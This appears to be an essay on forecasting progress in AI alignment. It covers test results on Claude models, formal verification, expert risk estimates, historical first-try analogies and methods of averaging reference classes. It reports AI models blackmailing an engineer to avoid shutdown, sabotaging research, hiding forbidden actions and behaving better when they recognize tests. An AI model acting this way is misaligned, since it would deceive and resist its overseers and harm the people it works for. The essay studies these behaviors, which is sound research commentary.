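Some programs continue but have given up their original goal. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems where it can measure its progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work and now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

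These changes are hard to score. Lindsey mostly cites urgency. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and someone has to find out why. Researchers who drop a goal for something more urgent might have been able to reach it, though people rarely drop a goal they are about to achieve.

Anthropic has met at least one dated safety goal. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a plan, set in February, to get better at finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards. The company wanted to have an internal method by January 1, 2027 that could match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished on October 6, nearly three months early. But this goal concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, had a clear test, and needed less than a year of work. If a forecaster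 gives it the same weight as Superalignment's goal, the success rate will depend mostly on how many small goals companies choose to announce.

### Teaching Claude why

The best-documented recent progress is on the safety subgoal of stopping models from misbehaving when they have a motive and an opportunity. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests built around fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The other two offer chances to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

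Researchers trained copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different material and measured how often each copy misbehaved.

| Training material | Tokens | Average misbehavior on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| AIs behaving well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with the AI explaining its reasons | 30 million | 3% |
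| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. In that material, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so it looks much less like the tests. It still worked as well as 28 times as much text that resembled them. A separate experiment cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories that portrayed admirable AIs but weren't about blackmail.

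Training a model on near copies of a test can make its score misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a near-zero blackmail rate this way, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Leike had cited the near-zero rate in January as a sign that simple measures work. They did work on blackmail, but a forecaster who treated that rate as a measure of general safety would have been too optimistic.

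Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that good behavior can carry over to new situations, but not that it usually does. They also say their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

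Suppose a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance that adequate safety methods will exist by 2036. If the forecaster thinks the May result was 90 percent likely if those methods will exist by then and 60 percent likely if they won't, the result raises the estimate to 33 percent. If Lindsey's finding was 50 percent likely in the first case and 75 percent likely in the second, it lowers the estimate back to 25 percent. These numbers are invented, but a year of real progress on a subgoal, together with a clearer view of its limits, plausibly should leave the forecast about where it was.

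A model that never misbehaves in 1,000 test runs could still misbehave in 0.3 percent of similar situations. The test results also provide little evidence about how it would behave in situations unlike the tests.

### Proofs about software

Formal verification, a safety-related task, now takes much less human labor. It means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never crashing on certain inputs. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, the best-known example, took 20 person-years. A kernel is the core program that controls what other software on a computer can do. "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

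The new proofs aren't comparable to seL4's, so it would be a mistake to multiply 123 by 20 and conclude that Claude saved about 2,500 person-years. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification says. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, a much weaker property. Still, a forecaster who assumed that producing a verified program takes 20 person-years would now be badly wrong, as would one who relied on the 117-year half-life to forecast conjectures.

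Verified software could help contain an AGI, because an AI that can't break out of its computer has fewer ways to do harm. But verification doesn't show whether the AGI does what its operators intend, since nobody has written those intentions down as a specification to check.

### Steam engine, Apollo or P vs NP

People at Anthropic have disagreed about how hard alignment is, and the company's "Core Views on AI Safety" (March 2023) described a range of possibilities without choosing one. In the optimistic case, existing training methods are nearly enough. In the intermediate case, avoiding catastrophe is possible but takes a large scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and the right response is to show this and stop others from building one.

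Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo moon program and P vs NP to impossible. P vs NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. It was posed in 1971 and is one of the unsolved Millennium problems.

These comparisons don't convert directly into years, because a timeline requires a guess about effort as well as difficulty. Apollo ranks as harder than the steam engine, but it took eight years from President Kennedy's speech to the landing, with about 400,000 people working on it at its peak. More than half a century passed between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's much better one. Three hundred researchers would need over a thousand years to put in as much work as Apollo's staff did in its busiest year, though AI can now do part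 of the work.

In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, rated the difficulty of alignment on this scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought most current models were pretty well aligned. If all that remained were training away bad behavior that people can easily detect, he would rate the problem as hard as the steam engine or easier. But he thought it was still very possible that alignment would be as hard as Apollo, because researchers hadn't yet met the problems that would make it hard. People can still check what today's models do by reading their output.

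Early in 2024 he had given separate chances that three problems would prove catastrophic:

- Learning to predict text, the first stage of training, might by itself produce an AI with bad goals (5 to 10 percent).
- Later training might bring out a bad character among the many that a model can imitate (10 to 15 percent).
- Rewarding AI for long projects in the real world, such as running a business, might teach it to seek power and hide its aims (20 to 25 percent).

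By late 2025 he had lowered his estimate for the first problem to between 1 and 5 percent. Researchers had seen the second problem, but only in forms that were easy to spot, and had hardly seen the third. If the problems are independent, the midpoints of his 2024 ranges give a 37 percent chance that at least one proves catastrophic. Lowering just the estimate for the first problem, the least worrying one, to 3 percent only reduces this chance to 34 percent.

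Leike was more hopeful two months later in *Alignment is not solved*, where he said he was more optimistic than he had ever been. His main evidence was that models had improved a lot in six months on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehavior from a model and another judges the result. He agreed with Hubinger that researchers were still working "on easy mode" and that nobody could yet align superintelligence. But he thought that instead of doing that themselves, researchers only had to build a trustworthy AI that was as good as they were at alignment research and whose work they could still follow.

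This plan has two weak points. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks that, like alignment research, have no clear right answer, but made little progress and didn't know why. A commenter added that human scientists catch one another's mistakes because they make different ones, while thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake and all miss it. Leike suggests having models repeat the most interesting results many times, but this helps less if the copies share the error.

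*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that developers aren't up to even that challenge unless they and governments take the danger more seriously. The history of steam gives this some support. Boilers kept exploding for more than a century, and engineers improved them partly by studying the wrecks.

Opinions spread further apart in 2026. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January David Dalrymple, who directs a research program for the British government, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent. In September Hubinger said that AI had more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) notes that he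 considered current risks low. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* reports that he also said Anthropic had no solution for aligning superintelligence and no clear signs of being on track for one. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who had argued with Sanders about the ten steps to AGI, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term."

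Some of these people are forecasting different events, so their numbers conflict less than they seem to. Someone can be optimistic about methods but pessimistic about timing, because good methods won't help if they arrive after superintelligence.

### First tries with rockets and reactors

The argument that alignment has to work the first time applies to an AI strong enough to overpower people, since operators can shut down a weaker one and learn from its failure. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Researchers can't safely experiment in those situations, so they have to train and test the AI in other situations and make sure its good behavior carries over to the dangerous ones.

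Other technologies give some idea of how often first tries work. Here are the first seven countries to put a satellite into orbit with a rocket of their own:

| Country | First attempt to reach orbit | Result | First success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1957 | Success | 1957 |
| United States | 1957 | Failure | 1958 |
| France | 1965 | Success | 1965 |
| Japan | 1966 | Failure | 1970 |
| China | 1970 | Success | 1970 |
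| United Kingdom | 1970 | Failure | 1971 |
| India | 1979 | Failure | 1980 |

Four of the seven first attempts (57 percent) failed. The true failure rate is probably higher, because the list includes only countries that eventually succeeded. It leaves out Brazil, which lost two rockets in the 1990s and a third in 2003 that exploded on the launch pad and killed 21 people. The Soviet success also wasn't quite a first try, since the rocket was a modified missile that had failed in several tests earlier that year.

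Reactors have a much better record on first tries. The first reactors in the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all started up between 1942 and 1948 without an accident. They ran at very low power, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had first built about thirty piles too small to sustain a chain reaction. More powerful reactors later had accidents. The core of Canada's second reactor was badly damaged in 1952, and a British reactor caught fire in 1957. Practice at low power made the first startups safe but didn't reveal everything that could go wrong at high power.

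Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, expects people to get this kind of practice with AI. According to Transformer, he argues that people can fail at alignment many times and recover, because models improve gradually and no new model gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Leike also expects to improve the safeguards gradually, along with the models.

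How much practice on weaker systems helps depends on how many flaws they share with more powerful ones. Suppose a powerful AI could have ten flaws, each with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody fixes it. With no practice, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. If nine of the flaws also appear in weaker systems and researchers fix all nine, the chance rises to 70 percent. If only seven appear in weaker systems and researchers fix those, it is 34 percent.

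Some flaws can be expected to appear late. Unlike a rocket, a model may perform better when it recognizes that it is being tested, and Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at recognizing tests. He also expects that more capable models could take on characters that hide bad aims more skillfully. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Researchers may therefore learn less from each round, even as they get more practice.

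A technology can work on its first try and still be unsafe. The space shuttle carried a crew on its first launch, in 1981, and brought them home. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Two of the program's 135 flights ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68. An AI company's estimate of its safety may also be too optimistic.

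The required standard could also be far higher than for rockets. Computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer, says companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" to reduce its risk to the levels people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroids. Dividing Amodei's 25 percent by a million gives 1 in 4 million. Five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, and none of those accidents threatened humanity as a whole.

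### Averaging the analogies

When a forecaster has many loose analogies, the method of averaging them can matter as much as the choice of analogies. In 2023, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by the economist Freitas-Groff, collected reference classes for human extinction from AGI. Some are based on how humans and other newly capable species affected the species around them. Others are based on known threats such as asteroids, inventions that once looked dangerous, defective products, and incidents with existing AI. Freitas-Groff weighted the estimates in each class by judgment and reported two averages of the risk over fifty years.

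| Class | Range of estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that newly capable species drove extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known threats to humanity | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Serious product defects | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Existing AI systems | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |

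The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by how many there are. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n estimates. For 10 percent and 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 percent and the geometric mean is 1 percent. Adding a third estimate of one in a million lowers the arithmetic mean to 3.4 percent and the geometric mean to 0.05 percent. High estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, while a single tiny estimate can greatly lower the geometric mean. The two means therefore differ by a factor of thirteen for species but only 1.4 for inventions, where the estimates are closer together.

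A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next most extreme estimate. The result then depends on how small that estimate is. The last row also contains a mistake, because its average is higher than the largest estimate in its class. He calls the whole exercise rough.

The geometric mean suits several noisy measurements of one quantity, when each is likely to be wrong by some factor in either direction. The arithmetic mean is better when a forecaster thinks one of the estimates is right but doesn't know which. The same reasoning applied to the easy and hard worlds, where the chance of success came almost entirely from the easy ones. The fates of island birds and large mammals aren't two measurements of one rate, so the arithmetic mean, 6.69 percent, is the better summary of the species class. That figure still depends heavily on whether people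 facing AGI resemble the animals that did worst.

Across his reference classes, Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He accepts that people can trade reference classes back and forth, as in Yudkowsky's "tennis," but thinks using them at least shows which comparisons a high or low estimate depends on. An estimate near 1 in 6, for example, depends on what humans did to other species.

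Neither average is the chance that AGI will be unsafe. Freitas-Groff separately estimated the share of resources now available to people that AGI would come to control, and his averages were 16 to 26 percent. People could consent to some of that control and benefit from it. But an AGI that took a fifth of the world's resources against its operators' wishes would be unsafe even if nobody died.
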